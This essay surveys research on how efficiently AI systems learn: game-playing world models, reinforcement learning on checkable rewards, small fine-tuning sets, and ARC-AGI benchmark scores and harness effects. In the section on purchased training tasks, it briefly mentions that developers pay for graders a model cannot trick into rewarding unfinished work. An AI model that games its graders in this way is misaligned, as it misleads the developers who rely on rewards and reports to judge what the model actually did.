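In a further experiment, Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all 2,541 hours of video but the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. On two measures of image quality, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement it got from having all the actions. This result is more promising for fields such as robotics, where video is easier to find than records of the actions that produced it.

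### Building in human concepts

Another approach is to give the agent some of the knowledge that people bring to a game. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that starts with general concepts of objects, physics, other agents and goals. Because the idea that things move and collide is built in, EMPA only has to work out the rules of a particular game, which it writes as a kind of program and uses to plan. Tsividis's doctoral thesis at MIT reports that a model of this type learned to play complex video games at a human level with a human amount of experience.

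Together with Dubey and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that much of the human advantage in games comes from priors. It doesn't show that people and machines would learn equally well from the same priors in general, because EMPA isn't a neural network and its built-in concepts suited the games.

Ahmed (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, points out that the early systems could express only a restricted range of rules and that their planning didn't scale to larger problems. Ahmed's system, TheoryCoder, has a language model write the rules as a Python program after observing the game. It still needs a list of objects and their coordinates instead of a picture, and relies heavily on concepts people wrote by hand. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) tries to have the agent learn those concepts too.

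TheoryCoder may need very little play to learn a game, but its language model's training data probably included descriptions of many games. That knowledge is a prior, like the concepts that Tsividis and colleagues wrote into EMPA.

### Whether imagined practice counts as experience

Steven Byrnes argues that imagined play should count when comparing machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing itself and, he says, trained on 40 million games. (Ye and colleagues give a figure of 21 million, which would take a person playing five games a day 11,500 years.) If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

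EfficientZero V2 is set to replay each recorded step about 256 times on average. If every replay includes a new search of 16 imagined steps, the agent takes about 4,000 imagined steps for each real one, which adds roughly ten months of imagined play to its two hours of real play.

One reply is that imagined play contains no new information about the game. Everything in the world model came from real play, so the extra practice is computation and wouldn't count as experience under Chollet's formula. Counting only real play is right for a robot that breaks when it falls, or for any task where real attempts are slow or expensive. Byrnes agrees that imagined practice is valuable in such cases.

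Another reply is that people also practise in their heads, perhaps mostly unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible. He argues that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the world, so the replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it.

Byrnes's objection doesn't change D(p), which measures data, but it is a strong point about how brains differ from these agents. If a person learns a game in two hours without imagining hundreds of millions of moves, the brain must be learning differently. AlphaZero also shows why counting real experience isn't enough. It had the rules from the start and played all its games in a perfect simulator, so one could say that it learned Go from no data at all. Reports on agents like these have to give the amount of computation as well as the amount of data.

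### What carries over to language models

The Atari results show that neural network training methods can become hundreds of times more sample-efficient within a few years when researchers make that their goal. Developers of language models have had less reason to pursue it. Rainbow's tenfold gain from retuning resembles the gain from stronger weight decay in language models, since in both cases the usual settings were suited to training with plentiful data.

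That doesn't mean language models could also become 500 times more sample-efficient. DQN was very inefficient to begin with, and each Atari agent learns one small game, which it can restart at will, and carries nothing over to the next. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, still lists sample efficiency as a major challenge because current methods need very many samples for every new task. By contrast, what language models learn from text helps with a huge range of tasks.

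World models could add more than any other part of this research. Reinforcement learning of language models generally uses real attempts, which makes sense when a program can check a mathematical answer with very little computation. Practice inside a world model would be more useful for work in which one attempt takes days, such as a laboratory experiment or a business project, but the model has to stay accurate for long enough. Dreamer 4's world model is accurate enough that a person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks, but its context covers only the last 9.6 seconds. Nobody has demonstrated a learned simulator that is accurate over days of varied office or laboratory work.

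## How much data models need after pre-training

For work that has no good simulator, developers usually add skills to a pre-trained model. Such a model arrives prepared, as people do, so counting only the examples it needs for each further skill is a fairer comparison. It also tests the objection that people only look efficient because of their preparation. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the number of examples is still enormous. According to Patel, a pre-trained model needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't.

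Models often need only a modest number of examples to learn a narrow task. On the 30 specialised tasks that Je and Raffel tested, a few dozen examples were sometimes enough, and accuracy tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000. On some tasks, accuracy barely improved until the training set reached a certain size, then jumped. The model's score before training was a poor predictor of how many examples it would need. A few hundred examples is a lot by human standards, since a new employee might manage the same work with written instructions and a handful of examples, but the gap is far smaller than a million-fold. However, most of these tasks only required choosing a category or giving a short answer. Developers now want models to do long tasks, which they teach largely through reinforcement learning.

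### Learning from checkable rewards

Suppose the task is a mathematics problem with a known answer. Training then goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a coding task, the program would run tests.
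3. The training software compares each rollout with its group. In a widely used method called GRPO, a rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software changes the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average rollouts become more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely.
5. The updated model writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

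If two of eight rollouts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### How much information one reward carries

A reward that only records pass or fail carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

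where p is the model's success rate. At 50%, that is 1 bit. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure is no surprise.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Average rollouts per success | Chance that 64 rollouts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | almost zero |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 53% |
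| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 94% |

A task with a 1% success rate therefore takes about 12 times as many rollouts per bit as one with a 50% rate. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026 and found that buyers of training tasks take this into account. Several wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One thought a developer might discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

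Hard tasks also tend to need long attempts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord, estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. When each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, reinforcement learning offers less than 1 bit per attempt. An attempt at a task that takes a skilled person an hour or two might run to a million tokens, in which case reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

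These figures are mainly about computation, because the model writes the rollouts itself. A million-token attempt uses no outside data beyond the task and its checker. Ord cautions that the figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is much more useful than other information. For example, whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters.

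Millidge expands on this last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge says that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well in practice than reinforcement learning. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should work better, because it gives the model something to learn from at every token. Millidge's explanation is that most of the information in imitation concerns incidental wording, which drowns out the part that matters for success.

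Rewards can improve a model while carrying very little information. In one of the single-problem runs by Wang and colleagues, the score on MATH500 rose from 36% to 64% within 20 training steps. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the rewards carried at most 20,480 bits, or about 2.5 kilobytes, which is too little to teach mathematics from scratch. Millidge accepts this and concludes that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is a small change from what the model already does. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model first learns from text that resembles the target work.

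### What developers buy

Patel thinks that producing the tasks and demonstrations for each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel cites job listings from data companies such as Mercor and Surge, including ones for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Models then practise each task far more than a person would. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas GRPO may use hundreds or thousands of rollouts.

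Spending on this is large. Barber and Denain report these prices for tasks and for "environments", the simulated software in which a model carries them out:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with an environment company | often six or seven figures a quarter |

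SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, counts more than 35 companies selling environments and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copies of websites. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

This supports Patel's claim that the industry makes training material for one kind of work at a time. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Ord suspects that the scarcity of information limits this transfer, so that models become very good at the topics developers chose but improve less at other topics.

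But the amount developers spend doesn't show how few examples a model needs, which someone can find out only by training with fewer. A million tasks would be 100 per skill if they were spread over 10,000 skills. Developers also pay for things other than the number of examples, such as graders that a model can't trick into rewarding it for work it hasn't done, which interviewees named as their main concern about quality. And developers may keep buying tasks long after a model is competent because they want it to be reliable. Mechanize, an environment company, estimates that the computation for training on one task costs around $2,400, so developers have little reason to save a few hundred dollars on the task itself.

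### Hundreds of worked solutions

Two papers tried this with competition mathematics. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) collected 59,000 questions with solutions written by Google's Gemini and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) selected 817 problems from tens of millions. Both trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the solutions and tested it on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American school competition.

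| Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% or 26.7%, depending on the test procedure |
| 817 (LIMO) | 57.1% |
| 1,000 (s1) | 50.0% |
| 114,000 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2% |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's own distilled model) | 72.6% |

The small sets evidently produced most of the improvement that much larger ones did. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that training on all 59,000 examples was not much better than training on their 1,000. But more data still helped in at least one case, since the model trained on 800,000 examples got about five to seven more of the 30 problems right.

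The model probably learned very little mathematics from so few examples. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set to be correct, yet training on them nearly doubled the score. The set seems to have taught the model to reason at length and check its work, which wrong solutions can also demonstrate. When Muennighoff and colleagues stopped the trained model from finishing and added the word "Wait", it often went on to correct itself, and the score rose to 56.7% without further training. Ye and colleagues likewise found that training on well-organised solutions with frequent checking gave a score about 15 points higher than training on solutions that merely listed steps.

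The paper's most telling experiment repeated the training, with the same 817 examples, on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size but less high-quality mathematics and code in its pre-training data. The older model reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for the newer one. The examples were enough for the newer model only because it had already learned the rest of what it needed in pre-training. By Chollet's formula, the 817 examples would be a small amount of experience added to a very large prior.

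The solutions also came largely from stronger models that had been trained with reinforcement learning, so counting only the 817 examples leaves out the attempts it took to train a model that could write them.

### Training on a single problem

Reinforcement learning needs even fewer problems, as the experiment with the sail problem showed, and it doesn't involve copying a stronger model. *LIMR* (2025) reports a less extreme reduction, with 1,389 selected problems working at least as well as the full set of 8,523.

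Wang and colleagues chose the sail problem by training on all 1,209 problems in their collection and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each one varied. This selection used all the data, but it wasn't essential, because problems near the bottom of the ranking worked about as well.

They then changed the answer key and parts of the training method, and these results are harder to explain as the model learning mathematics. The method normally includes a term that encourages varied output, and they also tried that term without any reward.

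| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Usual answer key, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Answer key changed to 4 | 57.0% |
| Answer key changed to 929725, which the model almost never gives | 64.4% |
| Encouraging variety only, with no reward | 63.4% |

About 70% of the improvement therefore needed no information about which answers were right. Much of it probably came from removing habits that had kept the model from giving answers it could already find. The remaining 11 points depended on the reward.

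The gains were also much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which specialises in mathematics, a single geometry problem raised the average from 17.6% to 35.7%. The Llama model may have learned less mathematics beforehand, so training had less to bring out. It had also already been trained to follow instructions, so its answers may have had fewer faults to fix.

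*One Sample to Rule Them All* adds that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked better than any single natural one. This is useful to developers, but it again concerns which example best triggers skills the model already has.

### Asking more informative questions

Developers also train models on human preferences. They show people two answers, record which one they choose, and fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual offline version, developers collect all the choices first, using answers from the original model.

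In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead updated both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The system then collected a choice for the pair on which the networks' predictions differed most. With a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same result as 200,000 with the offline method.

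One of their prompts asks whether a remark about getting water from food is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A rater would choose between them more or less at random, so by the formula for H(p) the choice would carry a full bit, but the model would learn nothing from it. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", because choosing between them would show how the rater interprets the remark.

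This gain is more plausibly an improvement in learning than the gain from carefully selecting a training corpus, because the system itself works out which questions to ask. It is also partly due to comparison with a weak baseline, since developers already knew that updating the model between rounds of questions helps.

A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, took the place of human participants and also scored the final answers. A system that learned this reward model's quirks would therefore do well on the test. The measured saving is about tenfold. Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving after a million choices, but this extrapolates both curves far beyond their data.

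The experiment wasn't designed to separate learning from elicitation. The raters' preferences were new information to the model, but the model had written all the candidate answers, so it could already sometimes produce the better ones.

### Reusing old attempts and old text

Most reinforcement learning systems for language models discard a batch of rollouts after using it for a few updates, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Game-playing agents instead store their experience and learn from it many times. Millidge thinks this works badly for language models because pre-training has tuned their weights so finely that learning from an outdated version's rollouts does damage.

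Reusing old rollouts may only need more care. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) stores individual rollouts, deletes them when they get too old, and always mixes them with a full batch of new ones. It mainly reuses the rollouts with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This method beat both ordinary GRPO and simple reuse across three sizes of Qwen3 model on five mathematics benchmarks. *ReFlow* (2026) also reduces the number of new rollouts by reusing old ones while controlling how outdated they are.

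In mathematics, making fewer attempts per problem saves computation but doesn't change the number of problems used. If each attempt required a laboratory experiment or an interaction with a customer, making fewer attempts would also reduce the amount of data needed.

Reusing general text while teaching a specialist subject saves data more directly. Fine-tuning normally starts after pre-training has finished and the learning rate has fallen close to zero. Kotha and Liang instead made the specialist text part of one continuous run and lowered the learning rate only at the end. Standard fine-tuning would need 2.8 times as much specialist data to match the results for instruction-following, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code. Finding the best mixture of general and specialist text multiplied these savings by a further 4.8, 2.5 and 1.5 respectively, bringing the total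 to between 13 and 16 times for all three subjects.

This is the clearest case here of a model learning something new. The general text had been filtered to exclude code, and Kotha and Liang measured how well the model predicted specialist text it had not seen, which depends on much more than the format of an answer. Their models had only 150 million parameters, so the savings may not carry over to larger models. Still, adding skills may seem to require more data than it has to, because of the way developers usually add them.

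They also tested mixing general text into the training of Llama 3.1 8B on Basque, which raised its accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning by 2 percentage points. The training used 200 million tokens of Basque, equal to Patel's figure for a whole childhood. The model already knew other languages and had probably seen some Basque.

### New abilities or old ones

The usual test for elicitation is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The argument is that if the model before reinforcement learning can solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, the training only made the solution more likely.

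Much of the evidence fits this. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the original model, given 64 attempts, could solve all 29 problems that training had turned from failures into successes. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that trained models recall far more facts in a few attempts, but that the original models nearly catch up by 256 attempts.

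Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied which tokens account for the gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. The choices differed at about 4% of positions, and replacing those tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

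Even 4% amounts to about 250 decisions per response, since the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, and the trained model had to run at every step to make them. Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same gain from the original model alone, by sampling in a way that favours its more probable responses. This didn't help consistently on the AIME problems, so training must have done more than increase the probability of responses the model already favoured.

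Pass@k can also be misleading, because a correct answer somewhere in a large sample doesn't prove that the model could reason its way to it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts. Even when the reasoning is sound, going from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to solving it nearly every time is a large gain in capability.

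There is also evidence of real learning, which the averages can hide. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved in 256 attempts, so overall pass@256 fell. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, short training mostly corrected the format of answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under marking that ignored format.

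Combining skills is a harder test because a model may know each skill without being able to use them together. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. The models learned each skill well but almost always failed on problems that needed two at once. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on two-part problems and then did much better on three-part ones. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40% to 69%.

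*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts worked well if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the training achieved nothing, although the model could do each part separately. Yuan and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, so the need for examples may depend on the setting.

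If a model needs such examples, it may not need many. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems slightly too hard for a model, then gave the model a teacher's guidance on a small number of them. Some rollouts then succeeded, giving reinforcement learning successes to reinforce, and pass@256 improved more consistently than with ordinary training. Patel's human experts play a similar role when they demonstrate work that a model never gets right by itself. The method may therefore need fewer than hundreds of experts per skill, at least for skills close to what the model can already do.

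## Whether trained models learn unfamiliar tasks faster

A trained model can also learn a task in context, from its prompt or from what happens during a session. What it learns this way is lost when the session ends, unless someone saves a record.

Brown, Mann and colleagues drew attention to this ability in 2020 with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. GPT-3 added pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 34.2% of the time with no examples in the prompt, 65.5% with one worked example and 80.4% with a longer list. One example isn't enough to teach arithmetic, so it must mostly have shown GPT-3 which of its existing skills to use, as the sail problem did in post-training.

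A language that hardly appears online is a harder test. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar of Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some translated sentences. Google reported that the model could then translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap et al., 2024) later found that almost all the benefit of such a book comes from its translated examples and very little from its explanations of grammar.

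More recent models can learn games this way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, beat a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But that data probably included a lot about the first Slay the Spire. It is hard to learn much from cases like this without knowing how new the task was.

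### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to go with his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every solver gets the same examples, so the score measures performance with a small, fixed amount of data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

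Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary, in which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had greatly increased pre-training over those years. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that the test used 100 private puzzles, but that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ones.

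The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for those in the first version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). By November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

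Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with the colours given as numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI's own code. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that these puzzles were well represented in the training data. It also describes how a developer could provide much more practice by having a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful reasoning. A puzzle from the private set would then no longer be very new to the model.

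A high score on ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't require much general knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Many competition entries combine training and use. In test-time training, a model briefly updates its weights on the few examples in a puzzle before answering it. This raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024. It is reasonable to count this as learning in use, even though the weights change, because the new data are only a few grids.

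### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and isn't told the rules or the goal. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens until it acts. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen.

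Dubey and colleagues found that people learn ordinary games quickly partly because they recognise things like keys and doors. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out pictures of familiar objects, along with letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It designed the hidden games to be harder than the public ones and different from them.

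The score depends on how many actions the player takes, including those it spends on working out the rules. Under the original scoring, the score for a completed level was

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²).

If the human figure is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1%, but official runs stop at five times the human median, so that attempt would end unfinished and score nothing. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are weighted from 1 to 5, so a player that matches the human figure on the first three levels but goes no further scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

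The human baseline was originally the second-best result among about ten people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made luck too important, since one unusually efficient run could set the standard. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median result for each level among players who completed it. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient result on one level can make up for a slightly inefficient result on another.

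ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. On the public games, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on those games. A model that scores 100% therefore learns these games considerably better than an ordinary person does on a first try.

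### The scores in 2026

A model plays through a harness, the software that connects it to the game. The harness sends the model each new screen, determines how much of the session so far the model can see, and carries out the model's chosen action. ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every model. ARC Prize also tests some models with a "provider adapter", which uses the developer's own settings for preserving a model's earlier work.

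| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | not listed |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not listed |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not listed |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

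The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal gives the standard scores for the later models. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7% in its table, but it was presumably the adapter, since the model's standard score is 81.2%.

On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks. The improvement was less sudden than it looks, because squaring the ratio of human to model actions gives very low scores to inefficient play. momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that squaring makes the score most informative only when a model is already close to human performance. If a model finished every level but always took the same multiple of the human number of actions, a score of 7.8% would mean taking 3.6 times as many actions as people, 30.2% would mean 1.8 times, and 62.7% about 1.3 times. Real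 runs also include levels the model never finishes, so these figures are only illustrative.

The test also changed a little. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize rewrote the standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry notes forward, and didn't retest six earlier models because of the cost. Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5% with the new prompt, so the wording can't explain much of the later improvement.

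### How memory changes the score

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters, enough for only about 42 screens of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

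OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long session instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The adapter made an even larger difference to GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score on the standard harness. The article also criticises reports for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

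That criticism of the comparison is correct, but the 99.9% is still a result about the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. The adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model access to its earlier actions and reasoning, as the human testers had to theirs. That seems a fairer way to measure how quickly a model learns than making it restart its reasoning on every move.

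Astra, evidently using the adapter, took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But it was much less efficient in other respects. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

Remembering more can save computation. On the standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. The maximum-effort run cost less despite the extra thinking because the model needed fewer actions, and each action requires another call to the model.

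### Better learning or practice on similar games

These scores could have risen because models became better at learning new games in general, or because developers trained them on many similar games. A frequently cited result seems to favour the second explanation. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write code to search its past screens. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of the game TR87 but 0% on the game BP35. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one.

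The researchers designed the harness around three other games and didn't have access to the rest of the public set at the time, so the scores of 97.1% on TR87 and 0% on BP35 show that their approach can transfer to a new game but sometimes doesn't transfer at all. Difficulty explains only part of this gap. Just 2 of 14 people finished BP35, compared with 6 of 12 for TR87, but at least ten people completed six or more of BP35's levels.

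ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives more direct evidence about what changed, using recordings of 160 runs by two earlier models that both scored below 1%. The models often identified what a key did without working out how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, so their prior knowledge slowed them down by leading them to waste actions on the wrong rules. Sometimes they completed a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level, where the mistake mattered.

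The later models handled the games differently. Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements, in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan ahead. Similarly, game-playing agents such as EfficientZero learn a model of a game and practise inside it, but Astra built its model in a single session, without changing its weights.

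Earlier models could do something similar with enough help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and then use it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the standard harness. Schema's scores are somewhat inflated, because the games are public and because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. Even so, models already had much of the ability by July, and newer ones may mainly have become better at using it without being told how.

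The same approach works on games its designers haven't seen. In June the research group Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize (2026), plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs then won the final competition, which used hidden games, with a score of 72.56%. However, competitors build their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the score also reflects how well Tufa Labs understood this kind of game.

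The commercial models may also have practiced on similar games. Anyone can play the public games, and people and programs had played more than a million rounds by the time ARC Prize published its analysis of the 160 runs. Developers were spending heavily on simulated environments for reinforcement learning. ARC Prize tries to discount gains from targeted training, but it can't inspect everything a model trained on.

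Memorising particular games is an unlikely explanation, because the test games are hidden and differ from the public ones. Training on thousands of other games with unknown rules is more plausible, and it would probably teach a model to explore, test its guesses and keep notes. A model that had learned those habits really would be better at learning new games, but a test made up entirely of grid games can't show how widely the habits apply.

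### Why training may be no more efficient

Models can become faster at learning new tasks after training even if the training method itself becomes no more sample-efficient. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, and it needs 200 actions to learn a typical new game. The developer then uses the same method to train another model on 100 trillion tokens, including many more games, and this model needs only 20 actions. The second model is ten times as sample-efficient at learning new games, but the training method is no more efficient than before, because the developer has only moved further along its learning curve by using ten times as much data.

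The developer used data in training to give the second model better priors, so the model needs less data to learn each game. It starts with better guesses about the rules and better habits for testing them.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is an even clearer case. The model's score on the public games nearly tripled without any change to its weights, so better training could not have caused any of the gain.

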